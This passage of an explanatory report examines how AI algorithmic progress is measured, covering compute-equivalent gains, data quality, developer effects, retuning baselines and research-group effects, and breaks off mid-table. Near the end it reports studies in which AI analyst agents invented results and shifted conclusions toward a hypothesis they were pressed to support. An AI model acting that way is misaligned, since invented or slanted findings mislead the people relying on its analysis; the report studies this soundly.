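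Another estimate covers *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed around 10x as much pre-training to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on several mathematics and science tests. Comparisons of two Claude models gave estimates from 1x to 100x, with about half of the gain coming from the new training and half from letting the model write for longer. The extra writing uses compute every time somebody asks a question, so the second half of the gain is not a saving in the usual sense.

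Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, based on all this evidence, was that software improves by around 10x a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

| Source | Period | Post-training | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | No | About 3x |
| Ho and colleagues | To 2025 | Partly | 6x; 1x to 50x across model families |
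| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Partly | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI's best guess | February 2026 | Yes | 10x; 80% range 2x to 50x |

These estimates are not fully independent, because Ho contributed to three of the four. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's list of work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no later estimate of the yearly rate. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) still cited a range of 3x to 60x, and in October *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used the 8.4-month halving time as an input. The range of 2x to 6x a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appears to be the confidence interval from the same 2024 study.

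Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and estimates only about 1.6x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a 2019 change to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, that made it practical to process much longer texts. The changed version performed slightly worse at any fixed length, so a measure based on training compute would count this useful invention as a decline.

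Progress appears to have sped up since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the highest score on its capabilities index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The training compute of frontier models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The faster rise is consistent with a large contribution from post-training, but Epoch AI has not converted it into a compute-equivalent gain.

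### How much of the remainder is better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is improvement in data. His clearest example compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which performs far better despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 also trained on vast numbers of artificially generated mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions. Millidge likens this training to preparing a child for an exam from birth.

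Millidge relied on experience rather than measurements, and described the evidence as "theoretically just vibes". The argument is also stronger against the later estimates, which rely on exam scores, than against Ho's 2024 estimate, which relies on the prediction of Wikipedia articles. Training on exam-style questions should raise exam scores more than it improves that prediction.

Millidge suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran much the same test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x and better recipes 3.7x. Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Multiplying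 the separate gains would give 44x, so by this measure much of the benefit of one disappears once the other is in place, although Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent.

The result supports Millidge for small models tested on fairly easy questions. Patel and Han think large models may gain less from careful filtering, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. They did not spend much effort on tuning, so a more skilled team might have got better results from some of the recipes.

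If Millidge is right, people deserve more of the credit, for the reason Brooks gave about labelled pictures. Laboratories now pay experts to write questions and model answers. Millidge compares these experts to the people behind the expert systems of the 1980s, who supplied rules instead of examples.

### The "secret sauce" study

The estimates so far leave out who built each model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, added it. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assembled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and fitted this equation:

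ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log odds of the model's score, y, after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute. The term δ has one value for each of three release periods and measures progress that all developers shared. The term ν has one value for each developer and is the "secret sauce". β₀ is a constant, and ε is the remainder for each individual model.

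The estimate of β was 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect on the log odds by β gives the equivalent increase in compute as a power of ten. Shared progress raised the log odds by 0.692 between the first and last periods. Since 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877, and 10 to the power of 0.877 is 7.5, this progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

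Differences in compute account for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Shared progress and developer effects together account for about 21%, and 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute accounts for 45%, shared progress and developer effects for about 19%, and 36% is unexplained. Developer effects alone account for between 14% and 34%, depending on the sample, although the paper's introduction gives a narrower range of 14% to 18%. The highest figures come from analyzing the 61 larger and 61 smaller models separately. Each of these samples is small and has a separate term for almost every developer, so some of that share could be due to chance.

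The differences between developers are large when converted into compute. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. But models from the same developer also differ greatly. After allowing for period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A company's general level of skill can't explain why its models differ so much, although the skill of the team behind each model might.

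The shared gain of 7.5x is less solid than it looks. All of it had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and the estimate for the last period is slightly lower. It also changes with the sample. The published coefficients imply the following:

| Sample | Models | Unexplained variation | Gain in log odds from 10x compute | Shared gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 47% | 0.79 | 7.5x |
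| Ten major developers | 122 | 36% | 0.89 | 2.2x (not significant) |
| Their smaller models | 61 | 32% | 1.10 | 1.7x (not significant) |
| Their larger models | 61 | 39% | 0.47 | 51x |

Extra compute helped large models less than small ones, while shared progress helped them much more. We would expect this if the best new methods help mainly at large scale. However, the samples are small, and in a separate check, Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in the effect of compute.

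### Compute at the frontier

The study finds that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. It compares the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. In log odds, the score rose by 2.5. By the study's equation, the extra compute added 2.9, which is more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developers added 0.3, but 1.3 was lost because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

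The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published one. If models that rely on such estimates are excluded, the best late model is DeepSeek V3, and compute contributes 1.5 to a rise of about 1.8, although the paper's printed breakdown of that comparison does not add up to its total. The choice of β matters more than the use of outside estimates. If compute helped frontier models only as much as it helped the larger half of the major developers' models, its contribution to GPT-4.5 would fall from 2.9 to 1.7, which is about two thirds of the improvement.

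Even if the estimate of 80% to 90% for compute were reliable, it would not mean that builders contributed only the rest. Training one model with 5,000 times as much compute requires engineers who can keep the run stable across many thousands of processors. According to Patel and Han, better recipes prevent failures that would otherwise make a large run impossible. The equation attributes the benefit of the extra compute to compute, regardless of who made it usable.

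### Reading the developer effect as skill

Mertens and colleagues define the developer effect to include fine-tuning methods, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence, so it measures more than the skill of each company's researchers. A team that moved to another company would bring its engineering ability, but probably not the datasets or teacher models.

Microsoft's estimated 60.5x advantage illustrates the problem. Its best-known small models of the period, the Phi series, were trained partly on textbook-style material that larger models had written, and Millidge cites them as evidence for the power of data. Nvidia's estimated advantage is about as large. The study's example of an efficient small model is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which matched a much bigger 2023 Google model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter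 model and retraining what remained, with the original as its teacher. The compute recorded for Minitron includes this retraining but not the training of the original model.

The comparison group has a similar problem. Most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, and the study assigns each version the training data of its base. A small developer that adapts one of Meta's models therefore counts as having used Meta's compute. The developer's apparent efficiency depends heavily on how well Meta's engineers did their work.

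A developer can also look efficient because it targeted the test, so a developer effect estimated from one exam reflects priorities as well as ability. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a mathematics test, the spread between models from one developer grew from 41x to 186x, which they think may reflect deliberate targeting. Rankings also change with the subject. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved locating photographs. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and below it in software engineering.

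Skill could still matter even if these objections are right. Building a good dataset takes skill, as does getting a small model to learn from a large one. Comparing developers can also reveal only differences in skill between them. If every company's engineers improved at the same pace, their improvement would appear in the equation as shared progress. The developer effect could therefore overstate or understate what builders contribute.

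There is also too little data on some of the companies that people most want to compare. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek over small developers are not statistically significant. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about 10x, but the estimate is so uncertain that OpenAI could have no advantage.

The study is also partly out of date. It excludes reasoning models, because nobody has published enough about the compute they use while answering, and its sample ends in March 2025, just after GPT-4.5 came out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored higher, 2.65 to 2.09, on the scale Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests. More training compute can't explain that improvement, which came from some mixture of better methods, better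 data, the people who produced both, and longer thinking while answering.

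## Retraining experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Released models differ in architecture, data, tuning and staff, but researchers who train their own models can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. For language models, the most detailed attempt is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and six colleagues published in November 2025 and revised a year later. They tried to rebuild the estimated 22,000x gain in efficiency from its parts.

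### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach's team trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built with today's standard components, on ordinary web text. They then swapped in one older component at a time and retrained the model, trying at least three learning rates for each version. They recorded the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all of them could reach. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each new component by comparing these amounts with the compute the modern version needed.

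| Old component | New component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers after each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them before it | 1.87x |
| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW, which gives each parameter its own step size | 1.67x |
| Marking word positions with fixed waves | Marking them by rotation | 1.44x |
| GeLU, a formula applied inside each layer | SwiGLU, a more elaborate one | 1.17x |
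| Older schedules for lowering the learning rate | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05x |

These gains are small, and multiplying them overstates their combined effect. The team built a "Retro" transformer with four of the old components at once. Based on multiplying the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55x as efficient, but it was only 1.33x. They made the same comparison for the whole step from the LSTM (long short-term memory), the type of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. The predicted gain was 21.7x, and the measured gain was 7.9x.

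The team's explanation is that an old part does worse in a model designed around its successor than it did in its own day, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. The loss measured in an ablation then includes this mismatch as well as the old part's own weakness. This is the opposite of the invented example of the new tool and the new way of using it, where the two changes were worth more together than apart. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted through many training runs, while a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7x, much closer to the prediction.

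### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The team next trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs over a similar range of compute, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated floor of the loss. A larger exponent α means that the loss falls faster toward that floor as compute increases. The fitted α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

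Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage depends on the amount of compute. Setting the two losses equal shows that a transformer trained with compute C matches an LSTM trained with compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so ten times as much compute makes it about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments it was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4, though the revised paper elsewhere gives these figures as 6.3x and 26x. The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the later refinements improve compute efficiency by roughly the same percentage at every size.

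The second change whose benefit grows with scale is a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. A given amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. A rule published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into a larger model, whereas the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule divides it about equally between the model and the text. Gundlach's team used published formulas to calculate the benefit of switching rules, without training any models. They calculated a gain of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7x at 10²³.

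Tables of progress list the Chinchilla rule as an algorithm, but it could just as well count as better workmanship, because the gain came from people measuring the same thing more carefully. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule it replaced to experiments that were too small, a count that left out some parameters, and a fixed-length warm-up period.

### The reconstructed total

The team extrapolated their curves to the compute that leading developers were using in 2023. They also included the Chinchilla calculation and an allowance of up to 2x, taken from other studies, for *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The reconstructed total is 3,360x. The move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule together contribute roughly 1,270x, or 88% of the total on a log scale, which suits gains that multiply. Everything else contributes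 about 2.6x. Another passage of the revised paper puts the total at 6,930x and the share at 89%. Both totals are three to seven times smaller than 22,000x, and better data and many small improvements could account for the difference.

On this account, much of what looked like steady invention was one idea from 2017 becoming more valuable each year as companies paid for larger training runs. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. For the same series of increasingly large modern models, the gain grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary modern transformer. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the paper's first version to compare gains between 2017 and 2025. The gain was 21,400x at the compute actually in use, but would have been 155x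 if every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This difference matters for forecasts in which hardware stops growing.

These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters and are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The gain from mixture of experts may also grow with scale. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7x gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate held in every variation the team tried, so it is much safer than any particular total.

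The exponents also depend on how well the team tuned the LSTM. They took most of its settings from a well-known 2017 study, which recommended *dropout*, randomly switching off parts of a network during training so that it does not memorise its data. Dropout suits small collections of text, but the team used a large collection of web text. Turning dropout off lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the team's curve for LSTMs, achieving the same drop by adding compute would take about eight times as much, which is as large as the transformer's whole advantage over the LSTM at the easier threshold.

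The team noticed and fixed the problem, but acknowledges that some undiscovered combination of settings could still shrink the gap or change how it grows. That happened with SGD, which researchers long thought unfit for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings at which it came close to Adam, AdamW's predecessor. LSTMs have had almost none of the large-scale tuning that transformers have received for years.

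### Why an untuned rival flatters a new method

A simple calculation shows how much unequal tuning can distort a comparison. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary with the settings tried, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher tries n settings and reports the best score.

The best of n tries falls below some value x only if every try does. If a single try has a probability Φ(x) of falling below x, the probability that all n do is Φ(x)ⁿ. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected best score:

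| Number of tries | Expected best score, in points above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

An inventor who tries 100 settings for a new method and 10 for the old one should expect to report an improvement of about 1 point. If the old method is run only once, at settings chosen without regard to the task, the expected improvement is 2.5 points. This can happen without cheating, because people naturally spend months adjusting what they are inventing. The table suggests that trying at least 100 settings for each method would reduce the problem, because the benefit of extra tries tails off. Beyond that point, even a tenfold difference in effort adds only about 0.7 points.

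The best score in a tuning search can come from good settings or from a lucky random starting point. Researchers can tell which by retraining with the same settings from new starting points. If the score holds up, the person or program doing the tuning found good settings.

### Three fields that retuned their baselines

Gundlach's team took their LSTM settings from *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), in which Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tested whether newer designs had really overtaken the LSTM. They measured perplexity, a form of the loss in which lower is better, on the Penn Treebank. The published scores were 78.4 for an LSTM from 2014, 65.4 for the newer recurrent highway network, and 62.4 for a design found by automated search. They gave all three designs the same modern forms of dropout and used a program to search for the best settings, which took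 about 1,500 trials for one version of the LSTM. With 24 million parameters each, the LSTM then reached 58.3, the design found by automated search 59.7, and the highway network 62.2.

Luck can't explain a change of that size, because scores varied by only about 0.4 when the three researchers retrained their best models from new starting points. They suspected that the highway network gained less from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. The result did not hold on a third, larger body of text, where the three designs scored about the same.

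Something similar happened in image generation. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce pictures by trying to fool a second network that judges whether a picture is real. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven variants with 100 random combinations of settings each, then calculated the best score to expect from any smaller number of tries. This is a real-life version of the table above. A supposedly bad variant could beat a good one if it was given more tries. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper.

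The choice of algorithm still made a real difference on each task. On photographs of faces, a later variant called WGAN-GP reached an error score of 30, against 55 for the original version. On handwritten digits, WGAN-GP was the worst of the seven variants, with a score of 20 against 7 for the original. A paper that reported only one of these tasks would have misled its readers about which version was better.

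Progress was most inflated in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a computer can, for example, find other photographs of the same bird species. Papers often claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave methods from 2006 to 2019 the same network and 50 rounds of automated tuning each. On bird photographs, the 2006 method found a correct match 68.1% of the time, and no later method did better. On cars and retail products, the best later methods beat it by three or four percentage points.

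The missing progress had several causes. Many papers copied poor scores for the old methods from earlier papers instead of running the methods well. One implementation behind those scores had set a key value of another classic method to 1, when the best value is about 0.1. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its method on a newer network with rivals on an older, weaker one. Most papers also chose their settings using the test results, which inflates scores as best-of-n selection does.

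These studies compared similar algorithms, so they don't show that algorithms never matter. The transformer appeared within weeks of the LSTM study and decisively outperformed the LSTM. Gundlach's team measured a gain of 7.9x even against an LSTM with carefully chosen settings.

### Optimizers with equal tuning

The same dispute has recently arisen over the optimizers used to train language models. AdamW has been the standard for years. A series of papers have offered replacements said to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few companies have adopted them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) investigated whether companies would benefit from switching.

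The four Stanford researchers first examined the baseline, AdamW. Many of the papers had used a learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3, a much larger model. Tuning the learning rate alone for a model of 100 million parameters made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the advertised gains.

They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals by the same procedure, in three phases:

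1. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. For AdamW this covered eight settings, including the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text processed before each update). They repeated the search for six combinations of model size and amount of text.
2. They identified the settings whose best value shifts with scale and retuned only those, for six more combinations.
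3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for a model of 1.2 billion parameters, where a full search would have cost too much. In a test with AdamW, the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the loss that a full search achieved.

They calculated a rival's speedup from how much text AdamW would have needed to reach the rival's final loss. If AdamW needed 1.3 times as much text as the rival, the speedup was 1.3x.

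No rival optimizer reached a 2x speedup over AdamW. The highest was 1.4x, on the smallest models, from optimizers such as Muon and Soap, which adjust each layer's parameters together as a matrix instead of one by one. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell to about 1.1x and no longer led to better scores on tests of ability. With the longest training, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten tests and the Muon model 67.0%. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

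They also showed how easily comparisons between optimizers go wrong. Lion, another optimizer, works best with one of its settings at about 0.6, where AdamW needs about 0.1, so a comparison that gives both the same value is unfair. Doubling the learning rate from its best value eliminated Soap's lead over a weaker rival. Rankings partway through training often reversed by the end. Sophia had a claimed speedup of 2x, and its developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than it should have been. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models of up to half a billion parameters.

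Other researchers have since challenged the finding that the advantage fades as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) derives rules for adjusting the settings to a model's width and depth. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a third matrix method stayed about 1.4x as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is right, part of the fading came from poor tuning of the new methods. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that default settings make AdamW look weak and that AdamW's settings can do the same to a new method.

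The sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (June 2026), supports parts of both positions. In the first study's setting, ordinary Muon again gained about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that directly controls the magnitude of the parameters gained 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. The modified version also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but people picked the settings for both runs by hand, so that result has the weakness the original study was designed to remove.

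The best new optimizers probably reduce the training text needed by between a tenth and a third at the sizes tested, and the claims of 2x seem to come mostly from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Setting one number properly helped more than any of the new algorithms did.

### What equal tuning leaves out

Experiments like these compare algorithms as if equally competent engineers had set them up. This is the cleanest available way to measure an algorithm separately from the skill of the people applying it, but the separation is incomplete because some methods have more settings than others and are harder to get right on a fixed budget. Lucic and colleagues thought it fair to penalise such methods, because anyone who used them would face the same difficulty.

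Tuning skill can also become part of the algorithm once somebody writes it down. The rules for adjusting Muon's settings began as research, and engineers can now look them up. In the retraining grid in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, for example, the newest recipe, OLMo 2, came with learning rates that its makers had already worked out for small models. For the six older recipes, Patel and Han had to estimate the best rates from a limited set of trial runs. Some of OLMo 2's advantage may therefore come from its makers' tuning rather than its architecture.

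Retraining a transformer today shows how much the invention improves performance, but not how hard it was to think of or how soon somebody else would have found it. Forethought argues that large runs make such discoveries easier, because at a large enough scale even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, and researchers would need less taste to notice the improvement. If so, laboratories with more compute will appear to have more insightful researchers. The argument is plausible for spotting a good idea among several candidates, but researchers still have to come up with the candidates.

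Gundlach's team used a single dataset throughout, so their experiments can't detect improvements in data. They cite a large comparison in which most common web datasets were within 3x of one another in efficiency, though the researchers who ran it claimed 10x for their own dataset. The experiments also leave out post-training. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from rewarding a model for correct answers changes with compute, and the experiment would be hard to design because the result depends on every earlier stage of training. Forethought expects that gain to grow with scale too, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can be rewarded, but calls the question deeply uncertain.

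## The same methods in the hands of different research teams

In the retraining experiments, one team set up every algorithm, so differences in skill between teams could not affect the comparison. Measuring those differences requires many teams to apply similar algorithms to similar data. The best-known evidence comes from *defect prediction*, the use of machine learning to find the parts of a program most likely to contain faults. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) combined published results from 23 research groups and concluded that who did the work mattered more than what they did.

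### The defect-prediction study

A defect predictor learns from program modules (files or other units) whose faults are already known. Its inputs are *metrics*, such as a module's size, its complexity or how much programmers have changed it. The *classifier* is the algorithm that learns to label new modules as likely faulty or likely sound.

The three researchers started from a review of 208 studies published between 2000 and 2010 and kept 42 that met their standards and gave enough detail. These contained 600 results, reported in many different measures. The researchers worked back to the counts behind each result and calculated a common score, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

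MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty modules that the predictor flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of sound modules that it passes, and FP is the number it flags by mistake. A perfect predictor has an MCC of 1, and guessing scores 0. Suppose 20 of 100 modules are faulty, and a predictor flags 20, of which 10 are faulty. It classifies 80 modules correctly, but so does a predictor that never flags anything. Its MCC is 0.375, which is in the field's most common range of 0.3 to 0.4.

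Shepperd and colleagues then sorted the results by research group, data set, metrics and type of classifier. They defined groups by co-authorship, so if A and B wrote one paper and B and C another, all three belonged to one group. They used an *analysis of variance* to measure how much each factor helps to predict a score. Predicting each score from its group's average instead of the overall average reduces the total squared error by 31%, so research group accounts for 31% of the variance.

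| Factor | Share of variance on its own | Share with all four factors in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Data set | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| Metrics | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Classifier | 8.2% | 1.3% |

The full model credits the factors one at a time, so the order matters, as it did in the example of the new tool and the new way of using it. Group went first because it accounted for 31.01% on its own, against 31.00% for the data set. Together they account for 42.2%. If the data set had gone first, it would have received 31.0% and group only 11.2%. The Shapley value would give them 21.1% each. So the headline result depended on a difference of 0.01 percentage points.

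Research group explains some of the variance that the other factors can't. When the researchers left group out, the share of variance the model explained fell from about 56% to 35%. Part of that drop comes from pairings of group and classifier, which account for 6.6% of the variance. Some groups got more out of a given type of classifier than others did, as we would expect if researchers know their favourite algorithm better than its rivals.

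### The dispute over the 31%

Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that groups reuse the same materials. A group that always works on easy data will look skilful regardless of its actual skill. Thirteen of the 23 groups had worked with only one family of data, and nine of those had used only NASA data, which come with a single type of metric.

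The critics therefore reanalysed only the results based on Eclipse, a programming tool whose fault records seven of the groups had used. Group and metrics still overlapped too much to go into one model, so the critics fitted a separate model for each. On its own, metrics explained 36% of the variance and group explained 19%. They concluded that the apparent effect of the group had more to do with researchers' habit of reusing data and metrics.

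In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* (2017), Shepperd, Hall and Bowes answered that Eclipse supplied only 126 of the 600 results, or 21%. They repeated the analysis on the 351 NASA results, which came from 14 groups and all used the same type of metric.

| | Group | Metrics | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eclipse, 126 results** | 3.6% | 17.8% | 2.4% (not significant) |
| **NASA, 351 results** | 21.2% | The same throughout | 4.9% |

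The NASA figure is a better guide than the original 31% to what the groups contributed, because metrics can't explain it and differences in data can explain less of it. Those differences could still explain some of it, since NASA's data come from several projects and a group may have picked the easier ones. The original 31% is too high, because differences in data could equally explain much of it. The Eclipse results also show that the group effect can nearly disappear, and in one of the critics' models group and classifier had almost equal effects. The finding that holds up best is that the type of classifier made little difference, even though the field ran most of these experiments to compare classifiers.

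### Thirty-six teams with the same data

Giving every team identical data avoids the critics' objection. A consortium led by the US Food and Drug Administration did this with data from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and published the results as *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (2010).

The project leader gave 36 teams from universities, companies and government six data sets with 13 outcomes to predict, such as whether a chemical would damage a rat's liver or whether a cancer patient would survive for two years. The teams did not know that two of the outcomes were the patient's sex, which is easy to predict from genes, and that another two were random labels, which nobody can predict. They built more than 30,000 models. They had to submit finished models before anyone tested them on new data, so they could not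 adjust a model to suit the test.

Seventeen teams attempted every outcome. Excluding the random labels, their average MCC ranged from 0.26 to 0.53. The best teams came mainly from industry and had many years of experience with such data, while the weakest were mainly graduate students and less experienced researchers. Four weak teams account for most of the range, as the other 13 scored between 0.43 and 0.53. Among competent teams, further skill seems to have added little on these tasks.

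The choice of algorithm also made little difference. The consortium concluded that good practice mattered more than the algorithm, and that simple methods often did as well as complicated ones.

### Skill, undisclosed choices and error

One team can get better results than another because its members are more skilful, because it made choices that it did not report, or because somebody made a mistake. Skill should help the team again on its next problem, but anyone who learns of an unreported choice can copy it, and a mistake stops affecting the results once somebody corrects it.

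MAQC-II is the best evidence for skill. More experienced teams performed better, and the differences between teams were similar when the organisers swapped the training and test data and had everyone start again.

The same project also documented choices that teams had not disclosed. Four teams used *k-nearest neighbours*, an algorithm that classifies a patient by looking at the k most similar patients, and got noticeably different results. One team had set k to 3 throughout, while another had tried odd values from 3 to 15. Unequal tuning of this kind distorts comparisons between algorithms, and here the tuning differed between teams that nominally used the same one. Every team had filled in a detailed, standard description of its method, but these still omitted many such settings.

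AI agents now let researchers study such choices with much less variation in skill. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents, running on two Claude models, the same ten years of stock-market data and six questions about how the market had changed. The agents disagreed widely, often because of a single choice. On trading volume, 95% of the variance came from whether an agent counted dollars or shares. Each model also consistently chose some measures more often than others. If the two models were research groups, an analysis of variance would find a group effect even though neither was making mistakes.

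Written reviews by other agents left the disagreement almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents imitated them. Human teams given similar questions had explored a wider range of methods, so choices probably account for even more variation among people. But these questions have no known right answers, so the experiment measures disagreement, whereas the defect-prediction and microarray studies measure performance.

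Undisclosed choices can also favour the answer a researcher wants, which is the bias that the 2014 study's title refers to. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested this in nearly 5,000 runs with four models and three data sets. They told some agents that a hypothesis was implausible and pressed others to find support for it. The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect.

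Bertran and colleagues also had another AI model audit every run for faults such as invented results, and it rejected a third of the runs. With neutral instructions, the rejection rate was 5% for the most reliable model and 29% for the two least reliable, so error alone could produce a large difference between "teams". Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the two conditions but did not close it. The remaining gap comes from choices that the auditor considered defensible, although the auditor was one of the models under test.

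Human teams make simple mistakes too. In MAQC-II, one team did well on some harder outcomes but scored 0.05 on a disguised test of patients' sex, where the median was 0.83. A median score on that test would have raised the team's overall average from 0.28 to 0.35, still second from last, so the mistake doesn't explain most of its poor performance.

Mistakes are common in published defect-prediction research as well. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found demonstrable errors in 22 of 49 papers. Its own random sample covered 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. In 24 of them, the researchers had not tested their predictors on data kept out of training, a fault that makes a predictor look better than it is. The 2014 study excluded papers with that fault but could not detect subtler faults.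 Only 19 of the 101 papers linked to their code, so readers usually can't tell whether a group's good result came from skill, an unreported setting or a mistake.

All three explanations for the 2014 group effect remain open. Shepperd and colleagues thought expertise and bias were both likely. They recommended that groups run experiments jointly, so that an expert handles each algorithm, and that researchers analyse results without knowing which algorithm produced them.

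### Why a share of variance is not a share of progress

The year of publication accounted for only about 1% of the variance, and the slight upward trend was not statistically significant. Because defect prediction showed no measurable progress between 2002 and 2010, the 31% cannot be read as the share of progress that came from people.

Where there is progress, the two kinds of share can differ completely. Suppose three teams use one algorithm in 2010 and have all switched to a better one by 2020:

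| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
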